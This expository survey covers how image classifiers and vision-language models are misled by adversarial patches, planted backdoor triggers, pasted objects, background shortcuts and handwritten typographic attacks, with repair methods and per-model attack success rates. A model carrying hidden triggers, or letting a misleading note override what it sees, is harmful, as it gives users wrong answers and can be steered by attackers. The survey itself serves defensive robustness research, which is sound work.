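*Suppress with a Patch* (2022) tested patches on object detectors and compared them with white patches of the same size in the same place, to account for the effect of covering part of the picture. By that measure, patches covering 5.8% of the picture succeeded more than 90% of the time, while patches less than 60 pixels wide (about 2% of the picture) succeeded less than half the time. The size comparison used only eight pictures.

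*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers, describes a fuller comparison. The networks classified traffic signs pasted onto photographs 256 pixels wide. The researchers put patches of three sizes either on the sign or in the top right corner of the background, and varied what the patches contained.

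| Content of the patch | In the background | On the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No effect at any size | Some effect, even from some small patches |
| Random noise | No effect at any size | Weaker than black, and almost none when small |
| A traffic sign of a kind the network had not learned | Varied, much weaker than optimised | Weaker than black, and almost none when small |
| Optimised for the network | Strongest | Strongest |

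A background patch leaves the sign intact, so it can change the classifier's prediction only by adding evidence for another class. Black patches and noise patches added none that mattered. Size limits even patches optimised to be as strong as possible. Those 48 pixels wide, which cover 3.5% of the picture, succeeded consistently, while those 16 pixels wide, which cover 0.4%, typically succeeded less than 20% of the time.

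Black patches placed on the sign also caused errors, so an optimised patch placed there may succeed partly by hiding the sign. But black patches caused more errors than patches showing noise or an unfamiliar sign, so hiding the sign was not the only factor. Perhaps the networks had learned to associate black shapes with particular signs, and so treated a black patch as evidence for those signs.

Brown and colleagues believe that optimised patches win because they are more salient, or conspicuous to the network, than anything in a real scene. The unfamiliar sign helps to test this explanation. It should be fairly conspicuous to a network trained on traffic signs, yet it was much weaker than an optimised patch. Being conspicuous is probably not enough unless the network also links the patch to one of its classes.

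Many of the networks in this comparison had planted triggers, like the smiley face that made a ResNet-50 output "bullfrog", and these almost always worked. Optimised patches of similar size and position were less reliable on networks without planted triggers. A trigger that a network has learned, even a plain coloured shape, can therefore change the output more reliably than a patch optimised afterwards.

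## A second object in the scene

Most photographs show several objects, so a pasted object often competes with other objects as well as the background. It can disturb a network's output even if training never linked it to anything else in the picture. Researchers have to separate this effect from that of a second object that training did link to the label.

### An elephant in a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors, not classifiers, by moving an object across a picture and recording how the output for the other objects changed. They cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. The detector missed the elephant at many places and labelled it "chair" at one. The elephant also affected the detection of objects at a distance from it. A cup and a book disappeared from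 the output at some elephant positions, and the label for a chair changed to "couch" at another.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 29 pictures and moved an object through each in steps of 5 pixels. At every position they matched the detector's boxes with those from the original picture. Two boxes could match only if they had the same label. The score for a position is

S = (sum of the overlaps of the matched boxes) / (the larger of the number of original boxes and the number of new boxes minus 1)

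The "minus 1" allows for the box around the pasted object. If the detector originally found ten objects and now reproduces nine of those boxes exactly, S is 0.9. The table gives the share of positions where S fell below a threshold.

| Positions counted | Below 0.5 | Below 0.7 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All, with matches between different labels allowed | 15.9% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
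| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Most of the serious changes occurred where the pasted object covered something. Where it covered nothing, S still fell below 0.5 at 4.5% of positions, so effects at a distance do occur but are uncommon. The last column is weak evidence of label changes, because a box that moves by just over 1% is enough to lower the score below 0.99. The experiment also had no control, such as a plain grey shape pasted in place of the elephant, to show whether it matters what the object is.

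The researchers suggest several causes. The combination of objects may be unfamiliar, but this can't be the whole explanation, because similar errors appeared when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph. The pasted edges may also cause errors, and small shifts in position can change a network's features. Non-maximum suppression, a step in which a detector deletes any box that overlaps a more confident one, may also contribute. If the elephant hides part of an object, the detector may lose that object's box and keep a neighbouring one that it would otherwise have deleted. Such changes can spread across the picture. Classifiers have no such step, so some of the distant effects may occur only in detectors.

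Rosenfeld and colleagues believe the main cause is feature interference, in which the features used to label an object also depend on pixels that don't belong to it. They illustrate this with a partly visible cat that a YOLOv3 detector labelled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label became "cat". Filling the area outside the box with noise then changed it to "dog". This is only one picture, but the same interference could affect a classifier, since each cell of its feature map also depends on a wide area of the image.

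### Digits with neighbours

In human vision, crowding is the failure to recognise an object because other objects are close to it, even though none covers it. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, tested small convolutional networks for a similar effect. They trained the networks to recognise the handwritten digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each shown alone, then placed other characters, called flankers, on one or both sides of the digit. The networks had no labels for the flankers, so training had not linked them to a wrong answer.

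Flankers reduced accuracy, and closer flankers reduced it more. Two flankers lowered it at least as much as one. The paper gives these results only as curves. Odd digits reduced accuracy slightly more than handwritten characters from other alphabets, which suggests that similarity to the target matters. But printed letters in unusual typefaces, which look least like handwritten digits, reduced it the most. About 40% of their pixels are white, compared with 20% for the handwritten characters, so they contain more edges to activate the network's filters.

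These networks used max pooling, so a flanker with many strong edges can replace the digit's own lower values. In the version that pooled over the whole map at the end, a flanker could do this from anywhere in the picture. Volokitin and colleagues also attribute the effect of distance to pooling, because it merges signals from neighbouring positions.

Adding flankers to the training pictures helped only when the test pictures had the same layout. Volokitin and colleagues trained networks on digits with an odd digit 120 pixels away on each side. These networks recognised digits better with flankers at that distance than without any, but when the distance doubled to 240 pixels, accuracy fell below the level for digits alone. The researchers conclude that a network would have to train on every possible layout, which is impractical. That may be too pessimistic, since they trained on only one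 spacing. Nauen and colleagues gave each training object a new background, size and position every time, and this improved accuracy on new composites.

The researchers also embedded digits in photographs of places. The ordinary convolutional network could not recognise them, but a network that processes the centre of the picture in finer detail could if the digit was near the centre. Both had trained only on isolated digits, so the ordinary network's failure resembles that of the ImageNet-9 network, which trained on objects against black and did badly on objects in real scenes. The similarity to human vision may be limited, judging by the title of a later paper, *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019).

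### A car, a background and a second object

A second object can have a much larger effect when training has linked it to the label. Li and colleagues, who also made the watermark test ImageNet-W, built UrbanCars to study two such links at once. Each picture is a composite with three parts:

| Part | "Urban" examples | "Country" examples |
|---|---|---|
| Car in the centre, which determines the label | Sedan, hatchback | Truck, van |
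| Background | Alley, crosswalk | Forest road, field road |
| Second object, on the right | Fire hydrant, stop sign | Cow, horse |

The network classifies the car as urban or country. The background matches the car in 95% of the training pictures, and so does the second object. The two matches are independent, so both match the car in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

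Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 whose overall accuracy was 97.6% when each combination of car, background and second object was weighted by its frequency in training. They report how far accuracy fell below that figure when the background, the second object or both conflicted with the car.

| What conflicts with the car | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy | Pictures given the wrong label |
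|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 15.3 | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Second object only | 11.2 | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| Both | 69.2 | 28.4% | 71.6% |

There are only two labels, so a wrong answer is always the label that the conflicting cue suggests. The last column therefore directly shows how often the cues override the car, which most accuracy figures can't do. One cue seldom overrides the car when the other cue supports it, but the two cues together usually do.

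The fall of 69.2 points is much larger than the other two combined (26.5 points). Simple addition can produce this pattern, so it need not mean that each cue strengthens the other. Suppose the car contributes 4 to the margin for the correct label, and each cue adds 3 if it agrees or subtracts 3 if it conflicts.

| What conflicts with the car | Margin for the correct label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
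| One cue | 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 |
| Both cues | 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 |

One conflicting cue lowers the margin from 10 to 4, which leaves the label unchanged. A second lowers it to -2, and the label changes. A test with only one conflicting cue can therefore make a network look much safer than it is.

*MiMu* (2025) reports that a network's performance with a background shortcut and a watermark shortcut together often falls between its performance with each one alone. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result because the two studies made different comparisons. *MiMu* varied whether training offered one shortcut or several, and the network relied less on the background when a watermark was also available. Li and colleagues tested a single trained network with one or both cues reversed. A network can divide its reliance between two cues and still fail badly when both are reversed. *MiMu* also points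 out that the pasted objects in UrbanCars have a fixed size and position, so the results may not carry over to more varied scenes.

### Why repairing one reliance can increase another

Li and colleagues tested several methods for making the network rely less on a cue. Some need a label that identifies the cue in each training picture. Two of these are GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the combination of class and cue with the highest loss, and SUBG, which resamples the training pictures to balance the combinations. The table shows the change from each network's overall accuracy.

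| Training method | Cue labels used | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| SUBG | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| GroupDRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| SUBG | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Each method reduced the fall for the cue it had labels for and increased the fall for the other. Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the other shortcut, but the labelled cue may have been offsetting that shortcut before the repair, as in Alavi's linear model. In the worked example, removing the background's influence lowers the margin from 4 to 1 when only the object conflicts and raises it from −2 to 1 when both cues conflict.

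SUBG with background labels roughly fits this explanation. Accuracy with both cues in conflict rose from 28.4% to 56.8% and was almost the same when only the object conflicted, as expected if the network ignores the background. With object labels, accuracy with both cues in conflict rose only from 28.4% to 30.7%, although the misleading object no longer had much influence, so the network must have come to rely more on the background or less on the car.

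Such a shift is plausible because a network learns mostly from pictures it classifies with low confidence. Once the second object no longer identifies the class, there are more of these pictures, and training on them makes the network rely more on both the remaining cue and the car.

Other methods don't need cue labels because they infer which pictures conflict. JTT, for example, trains a network briefly, then gives more weight to the pictures it got wrong and trains again. The result depends on when the first training stops, because the cues become influential at different times. After one epoch, the ordinary network's predictions matched the background's type in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the second object's type in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When the first network stopped after one epoch, JTT mainly reduced reliance on the background, and the final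 falls were 8.1 points for the background and 13.3 for the object. When it stopped after two, JTT mainly reduced reliance on the object instead, and the falls were 23.3 and 5.3.

### Last-layer ensembling

To repair several reliances together, Li and colleagues proposed the last-layer ensemble. It has one shared network for computing features, followed by several alternative last layers. On UrbanCars it works as follows:

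1. Make altered training pictures by swapping backgrounds between the two classes, and others by swapping second objects.
2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture and one on the unaltered pictures.
3. Train another small classifier to recognise which kind of alteration a picture has.
4. For a new picture, average the logits of the last layers, with more weight on those whose kind of alteration the small classifier considers likely.

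If that classifier gives "swapped background" a probability of 0.8, the last layer trained on swapped backgrounds has most of the influence on the result. The researchers keep the layers separate because training one layer on every alteration can cause conflicts. For example, changing a picture's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

On UrbanCars, the method reduced the accuracy drops to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. Accuracy with both cues in conflict rose from 28.4% to 90.8%, and overall accuracy was still 96.7%. Much of this improvement probably comes from the altered pictures, which break the links between the cues and the label.

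The researchers compared the ensemble with a single last layer trained on all the alterations, but only on ImageNet. The carton watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points before any repair, by 6.7 with the single layer and by 6.2 with the ensemble. The ensemble reduced reliance on backgrounds more than the single layer did. For both approaches, someone must know the shortcuts in advance and be able to alter them.

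### Following a cue through the network

A repair could also act on the cue's features inside the network, if those features stay at the cue's location. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used UrbanCars and Waterbirds to test how long the features stay there. Waterbirds consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

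For each picture, Wang and Lu made a matched "cue-free" copy. In UrbanCars, they removed the second object by restoring the background behind it. When the cue was the background, they replaced it with one of the opposite type, so a waterbird on a lake might reappear in a forest. These background copies therefore contain the opposite cue rather than no cue.

They ran both pictures through the same network and stopped at a chosen layer. They replaced the cells in the cue's area of the original's features with the corresponding cells from the copy, then ran the remaining layers. They repeated this separately at 17 points in a ResNet-50 and 13 in a vision transformer.

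Two measures describe the result at each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two sets of features that lies in the cue's own area:

locality = (difference inside the cue's area) / (total difference)

Withdrawability measures how much of the cue's effect the swap removes, using the logit of the class that the network predicted for the original picture:

withdrawability = (original logit − logit after the swap) / (original logit − logit of the copy)

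Suppose the logit for "waterbird" is 6 for the original and 2 for the copy. The cue's full effect is then 4. If a swap at a middle layer lowers the logit from 6 to 2.8, withdrawability is 3.2 / 4 = 0.80. The table adds two other layers, with invented values for locality.

| Layer of the swap | Logit after the swap | Withdrawability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 2.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
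| Late | 5.6 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

By the middle layer, most of the difference lies outside the cue's area, but replacing the features inside the cue's area still removes most of the effect. At the late layer, replacing them removes almost none of it. Wang and Lu call this lock-in, and say it starts at the first of three successive layers with a withdrawability of at most 0.2.

Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93% of the validated cases, depending on the dataset and network. It began at a median depth of 57 to 66% of the way through the network, slightly earlier in the transformers. In 80 to 89% of the cases where the researchers could tell when both changes happened, locality fell before withdrawability did.

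### Where the effect goes

Lock-in is partly built into a transformer. A standard vision transformer takes its final answer from an extra token, the class token, which gathers information from the picture's patches. Wang and Lu never replace this token, so a swap after the last layer can't change the answer, and withdrawability must eventually reach zero. The informative result is that the cue's effect has usually left the cue's patches well before the last layer.

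The result is more surprising for ResNet-50. Its logits are averages over the cells of the final feature map, so withdrawability at the last layer is exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the replaced cells. When the cue is the background, the swap replaces every cell that is at least a quarter background. If withdrawability is still below 0.2 at that layer, more than 80% of the background's effect must come from the few cells that the bird almost fills. Those cells depend on pixels outside the bird, but usually only weakly on distant ones, so an independent check would be valuable.

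If the result holds, the background acts mainly by changing the object's features, which the additive model doesn't allow for. Bersch and colleagues found signs of the same effect in their composites.

In Wang and Lu's controls, replacing one background with another of the same type did not reproduce the pattern, and neither did swapping features in random areas of the same size. The second control can't apply to a background that fills more than half the picture, because no separate area of that size exists. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it. With the threshold set at 0.1 instead of 0.2, lock-in occurred in 79% of cases and began at a median depth of 69%. At 0.3, the figures were 94% and 56%.

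The researchers kept a pair of pictures only if removing the cue lowered the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5. About half the pairs that passed the quality checks met this condition. The condition excludes pictures in which the network correctly recognised the bird despite a misleading background, since removing that background would normally raise the bird's logit. The results therefore describe cues that supported the network's answer and provide little evidence about cues that the rest of the picture outweighed.

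### Resetting a cue before lock-in

Wang and Lu's repair, Evidence Reset, changes the cue's features before lock-in. During training, it looks for the layer with the highest value of

(1 − locality) × withdrawability

In the example, the values are 0.095, 0.48 and 0.07, so the middle layer is the best choice. A small network learns to choose the layer using the picture and a mask that marks the cue's area. A second network learns to fill that area with cue-free features, based on the surrounding features. The classifier doesn't change, and the method needs the cue-free copy only during training.

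The researchers compared the repairs by worst-group accuracy, a network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and cue. Waterbirds has four such combinations and UrbanCars has eight. The figures are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| JTT | 88.2% | 65.0% |
| DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced pictures | 89.8% | 66.2% |
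| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer ensemble | not tested | 72.1% |
| Removing the cue from the picture | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset at the best single layer for all pictures | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |
| Reset at the target layer computed with the cue-free copy | 94.8% | 79.1% |

The fairest comparison is between Evidence Reset and a reset at the same layer for every picture, because both use the same information. Choosing the layer for each picture adds 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars. The first five methods in the table receive no mask of the cue in test pictures, so they face a harder task.

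The comparison with the last-layer ensemble is doubtful for another reason. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with the ensemble averaged 90.8% over the two combinations where both cues conflict. Neither accuracy can exceed 100%, so the lower one must be at least 81.6%. Wang and Lu report only 70.6% for the ensemble with a ResNet-50, and 76.0% for Evidence Reset. For ordinary training, the discrepancy is reversed. Wang and Lu report a worst-group accuracy of 45.8%, while the figures from Li and colleagues imply at most 28.4%. The two papers may have used different test pictures, since Wang and Lu count 1,000 and Li and colleagues count 500.

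Evidence Reset tests a repair that leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. On UrbanCars, resetting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, and resetting only the second object raised it to 65.8%. Resetting the background and then the object, each at its own layer, raised it to 80.1%. After one cue was reset, Wang and Lu's measure of the other cue's remaining influence rose by only 4 or 5%. Because the weights were fixed, this small rise can't come from the network learning to rely more on the other cue.

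The need for a mask limits the method's use. Someone must already suspect a cue and know where it is in each new picture. In a test on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with exact masks and 70.7% when holes removed 40% of the mask's area. Masks that were too large did less harm than masks with parts missing. (The starting figure is well below the 93.8% in the main comparison, so the size of the drop is more informative than the level.)

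Both main datasets consist of composite images in which the cue has a clean outline and researchers can remove it exactly. Wang and Lu also found lock-in in 84 to 89% of cases on ImageNet-9 and on Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated dog pictures. The pairs from those collections also have replaced backgrounds, so the experiments don't show how a cue from an unedited photograph spreads through a network.

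## Written words stuck on objects

A written word can act like any other planted mark, as a shape that appears with a class in training. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested this with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers captioned along the bottom. In one training set, every cab picture carried the word "cab". In others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in a known share of the pictures, called the noise level, so a noise level of 30% corresponds to a match probability of 0.70. The researchers trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and tested them on pictures without captions.

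A network that relies on the picture should still do well on this test, while one that relies on the caption should fail. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture at every noise level. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, so the networks relied on the caption when it was dependable and on the picture when it was not. Cab features may be easier to extract, but the experiment doesn't show why the classes differ.

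Testing on pictures without captions can show whether a network fails to recognize an object when the caption is missing, but not whether a wrong caption would mislead it. Like the networks trained with a three-pixel line, the cab networks might still have followed a wrong cue, such as the word "cucumber" on a cab, but the experiment didn't include images with conflicting captions.

### What people could tell from heatmaps

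Kim and colleagues used these networks to check their method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A linear classifier learns to separate a network's features for examples of a concept, such as captions on scrambled pictures, from its features for other examples. The direction that separates the two sets of features is the concept's vector. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the class's logit. If the step raises the "cab" logit for 80 of 100 cab pictures, the score is 0.8. The networks' TCAV scores closely followed their results on pictures without captions.

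Heatmaps (saliency maps) did much worse. Fifty people looked at pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. High confidence was about as common in wrong answers as in right ones. For the cab network trained without noise, people thought the caption mattered more, although the picture did. For the one trained with 100% noise, where the captions were useless, they saw no clear difference between the two.

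Heatmaps did expose the copyright tag on horse photographs, but that task was easier because the tag stood out in an otherwise unimportant corner. Here, both regions were highlighted, and people had to judge which one mattered more.

### Why CLIP treats words as evidence

Kim and colleagues' networks processed "cab" only as a pattern of pixels, whereas CLIP also learns what words mean. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of an apple", and chooses the closest match.

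Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture. A photograph of a book may show its title, for example, and the caption may repeat it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls these parrot captions. Reading the words is an excellent way to match such a picture with its caption, so training rewards it. The words are a valid cue for this task, but they become a spurious one when someone uses the trained model to name objects.

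*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that many features inside CLIP respond both to a thing and to its name. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another, according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". A later layer adds up such features, and the activation of one alone doesn't indicate whether the object or the text caused it.

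### The apple and the iPod

The researchers put handwritten labels on household objects to test whether this would change CLIP's output. In the best-known example, which The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduces, CLIP classified an apple as an "iPod" when it had a paper note reading "iPod" on it. Such attacks, now called typographic attacks, require only pen and paper.

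To measure a success rate, Goh and colleagues also tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They pasted eight copies of a word at fixed places in each picture and counted a success when the intended class became the most likely one. Four of their results are below.

| Text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
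| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best text succeeded on 97% of pictures. Covering part of the picture can hardly explain such rates, because the text succeeded only if the classifier chose one particular class out of a thousand. But the researchers had searched for text that worked well, so the rates don't show how often a typical word would succeed.

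The effect on a single picture could be very large. Pasting eight copies of the word "pizza" onto a photograph of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" from at most 1.9% to 83.7%, a rise of at least 5.5 in log-odds. However, the classifier had given "Chihuahua" a probability of only 17.5% before the paste, so there was no strong prediction to overturn.

### Handwritten notes in real photographs

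These results are now dated, and later models vary widely. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs covering 660 kinds of object. Each photograph shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and each has two edited copies. In one, the note is blank, which makes it a good control paste. In the other, the word appears in a digital font.

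The models had to choose between the object and the word, so a wrong answer almost always means that the model chose the word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last six models are assistants that combine a vision model with a large language model. Labels such as 7B and 34B give a model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
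| CLIP, large, trained by OpenAI | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP, smaller, trained on LAION | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| SigLIP, a relative of CLIP | 99.7 | 87.3 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

The word therefore determined the answer for about two thirds of the photographs shown to OpenAI's large CLIP model and about 3% of those shown to GPT-4o. Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and digital words by 36.

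The LLaVA models get their image features from the same large CLIP model that performs so badly on its own. The 34B version was still right 84.9% of the time with a note present, so those features must contain plenty of information about the object. In plain CLIP, the word seems to outweigh that information in the final comparison without erasing it. Using a less susceptible image encoder did not make a LLaVA model more resistant.

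Training data also affects how well CLIP models classify pictures containing handwritten words. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one CLIP design trained on ten collections, and their accuracy on such pictures ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The version trained on a large unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, but accuracy fell to 71.2% when an OpenAI CLIP model had selected the pictures whose captions fitted best. This filter probably kept more pictures with parrot captions, which repeat the text visible in the picture, because a CLIP model that recognizes text would rate them as a close match.

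A high score doesn't always mean that a model weighs the evidence well. A small CLIP model trained on less of the same web data scored 88.1% with blank notes and 89.8% with handwritten words. The words probably didn't lower its score because it had barely learned to recognize text.

Averaged over the 99 models, accuracy fell as the note took up more of the photograph, though the researchers give this only as a curve. Larger notes may also have appeared beside smaller or less visible objects, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of text size. The number of weights in a CLIP model had no clear relation to its accuracy.

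### Reliance with a matched control

All the commercial assistants in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested 40 open models, including some from 2026, and compared a model's reliance on written text with its reliance on scene context. They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a keyboard in the image?" and defined reliance as

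reliance = error when the cue misleads − error under a matched control

To test scene context, they erased every copy of an object from a photograph and left the objects that usually appear with it. For example, they removed a keyboard but kept the monitor and mouse. A model that relies on the scene will still answer "yes" when asked whether the picture contains a keyboard. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited picture. This accounts for any damage from the editing and for a general tendency to answer "yes".

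To test the effect of text, they left the object visible and pasted in the false statement that it was absent. As a control, they pasted in a sentence that matched the picture. The error rates below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the keyboard is erased | 34% | 28% |
| Wrong about the giraffe in the same picture | 6% | 20% |
| Reliance on scene context | 0.28 | 0.08 |
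| Wrong when text denies a visible keyboard | 12% | 45% |
| Wrong when text confirms it | 7% | 5% |
| Reliance on text | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Model B often outputs "yes" whatever the question, and only 8 points of its error come from the objects that usually appear with a keyboard. Without the control, the two models would seem about equally dependent on the scene.

The text control is less neutral, because a sentence that confirms the keyboard may help the model. Part of model B's 0.40 could therefore come from losing that help rather than from the denial itself. A control sentence about something unrelated would separate the two effects.

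Shift-Reliance Alignment uses these measurements to predict a model's error on a new set of pictures:

predicted error = ordinary error + sum over cues of (reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads)

Suppose the ordinary errors are 10% for model A and 14% for model B. If the scene misleads on half of the questions and text on none, the predicted error rates are 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 24% for A and 18% for B. If text misleads on half and the scene on none, they are 12.5% for A and 34% for B. Which model is better therefore depends on which cue misleads more often.

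### Scene context against pasted text

Neither text nor context had the stronger influence in every real model. Among the 18 models that Mohammad and Younis used to develop the method, reliance on text did not reliably predict reliance on context (the rank correlation was −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20). Models differed about three times as much in their reliance on text as in their reliance on context.

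The researchers plot most of the individual scores, but their text allows a few comparisons:

- The Qwen models were susceptible to text in all four styles tested, including a bare label that misled most other models least. In a separate test on Waterbirds, misleading text changed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer, while swapped backgrounds barely affected the accuracy of any model. Text clearly won there.
- InternVL3-14B relied more on scene context than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, by 0.21. When most questions were about missing objects whose companions were present, the method usually chose the Qwen model.
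- InternVL3-1B was the method's usual choice when text could deny a visible object, so its reliance on text must be comparatively low.
- LLaVA-1.5-7B followed neither cue much on Waterbirds, but a misleading hint in the question changed its answer. It also could not read the small pasted labels in another test.

These comparisons don't test the scene directly against the text. The erased keyboard can lead a model to a false "yes", while the denial can lead it to a false "no" only by overriding a visible object as well as its surroundings. The scene measurement is also flawed because an erased object can leave a shadow or other trace. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 pictures. Excluding those pictures lowered the average reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228 but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

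Reliance on text also depends on what the text says. A model may be easily misled by a word that names an absent object but little affected by a sentence that denies a visible one. To imitate the handwritten notes in SCAM, Mohammad and Younis pasted the name of an absent object into images and asked whether that object was there. Reliance on these words predicted which models the real notes would mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.76 over 30 models and 0.93 over nine not used to design the method. Reliance on sentences that deny an object had a correlation of −0.50 with the same outcome.

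On the real notes, even the best of the 30 open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 11.5% of the questions wrong. Half of the questions were about the written word and half about the real object, so the notes could have caused a false "yes" on at most about 23% of the photographs.

Confidence gave little warning. When a pasted sentence misled a model, its mean confidence was still 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures.

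### When a word is good evidence

A photograph of a closed tin does not show what is inside. The word "tomatoes" on the label is the best evidence available, and a classifier that ignored it would do worse. The same is true of a shop sign.

The error in the apple example arises partly because the classifier gives the word too much weight. Suppose a word in a photograph names the right one of two possible objects 95% of the time. In an ideal classifier, the word would shift the margin by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. That is enough to decide the label for a tin, where the rest of the picture favours neither option. A clearly visible apple with a margin of 6 would still have a probability of about 96% after a contradictory word was taken into account. A classifier that gave the word a weight of 8 would still label the tin correctly but would mislabel the apple.

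Ordinary test pictures rarely show whether a classifier gives written words too much weight. In Mohammad and Younis's uncurated test sets, the pictures for 32% of the questions contained text, but the text never contradicted the presence of the object being asked about.

Whether the written word is a wrong answer also depends on the question. If the only options are "apple" and "iPod", neither describes an apple with a note on it. The label "iPod" might be useful to someone searching a photo collection for that word, but not to someone sorting fruit. Westerhoff and colleagues asked the assistants which entity the picture showed, so the written word was a wrong answer. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.

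Assistants can be better at reading without making more errors of this kind. Westerhoff and colleagues found that assistants with larger language models generally did better on reading tests and were also less likely to follow a misleading note. This suggests they used the same word differently depending on what the question required.

### Switching off the parts that read

Plain CLIP has no such flexibility, so Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, removed some of its ability to read. Each self-attention layer in a vision transformer contains several heads, which mix information between patches separately. The method looks for heads that carry text into the class token, which provides the final answer:

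1. Add text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measure how much of each head's attention goes to that area.
2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Starting from the top, switch off each head's contribution to the class token if doing so improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
4. Stop when ordinary accuracy would fall by 1 point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

This switched off at most 10.1% of the heads and required no retraining. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose by up to 22 points on pictures with misleading words and fell by less than 1 point on ordinary pictures.

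Accuracy fell slightly more on some other collections, with one large model losing 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food. Aircraft often carry lettering and photographs of food may include labels, so the model may have needed that text to classify some of the images it got wrong. Tests on tins or shop signs would probably show a larger loss. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models for uses where the danger of misleading text outweighs the benefit of being able to read it.

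A newer version of this method is meant to avoid losing accuracy on pictures without text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, suppress a reading head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. This preserves nearly all of the ordinary accuracy. But the trigger depends on whether text is present, not on whether it is misleading, so a shop sign could set it off just as a note on an apple does.

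## Plasters on skin photographs and markers on X-rays

Clinic staff lay rulers and coloured patches beside moles, and they add letters to X-rays to show the left or right side of the body. These additions are not signs of disease, but they can correlate with a diagnosis if one clinic uses them more than another.

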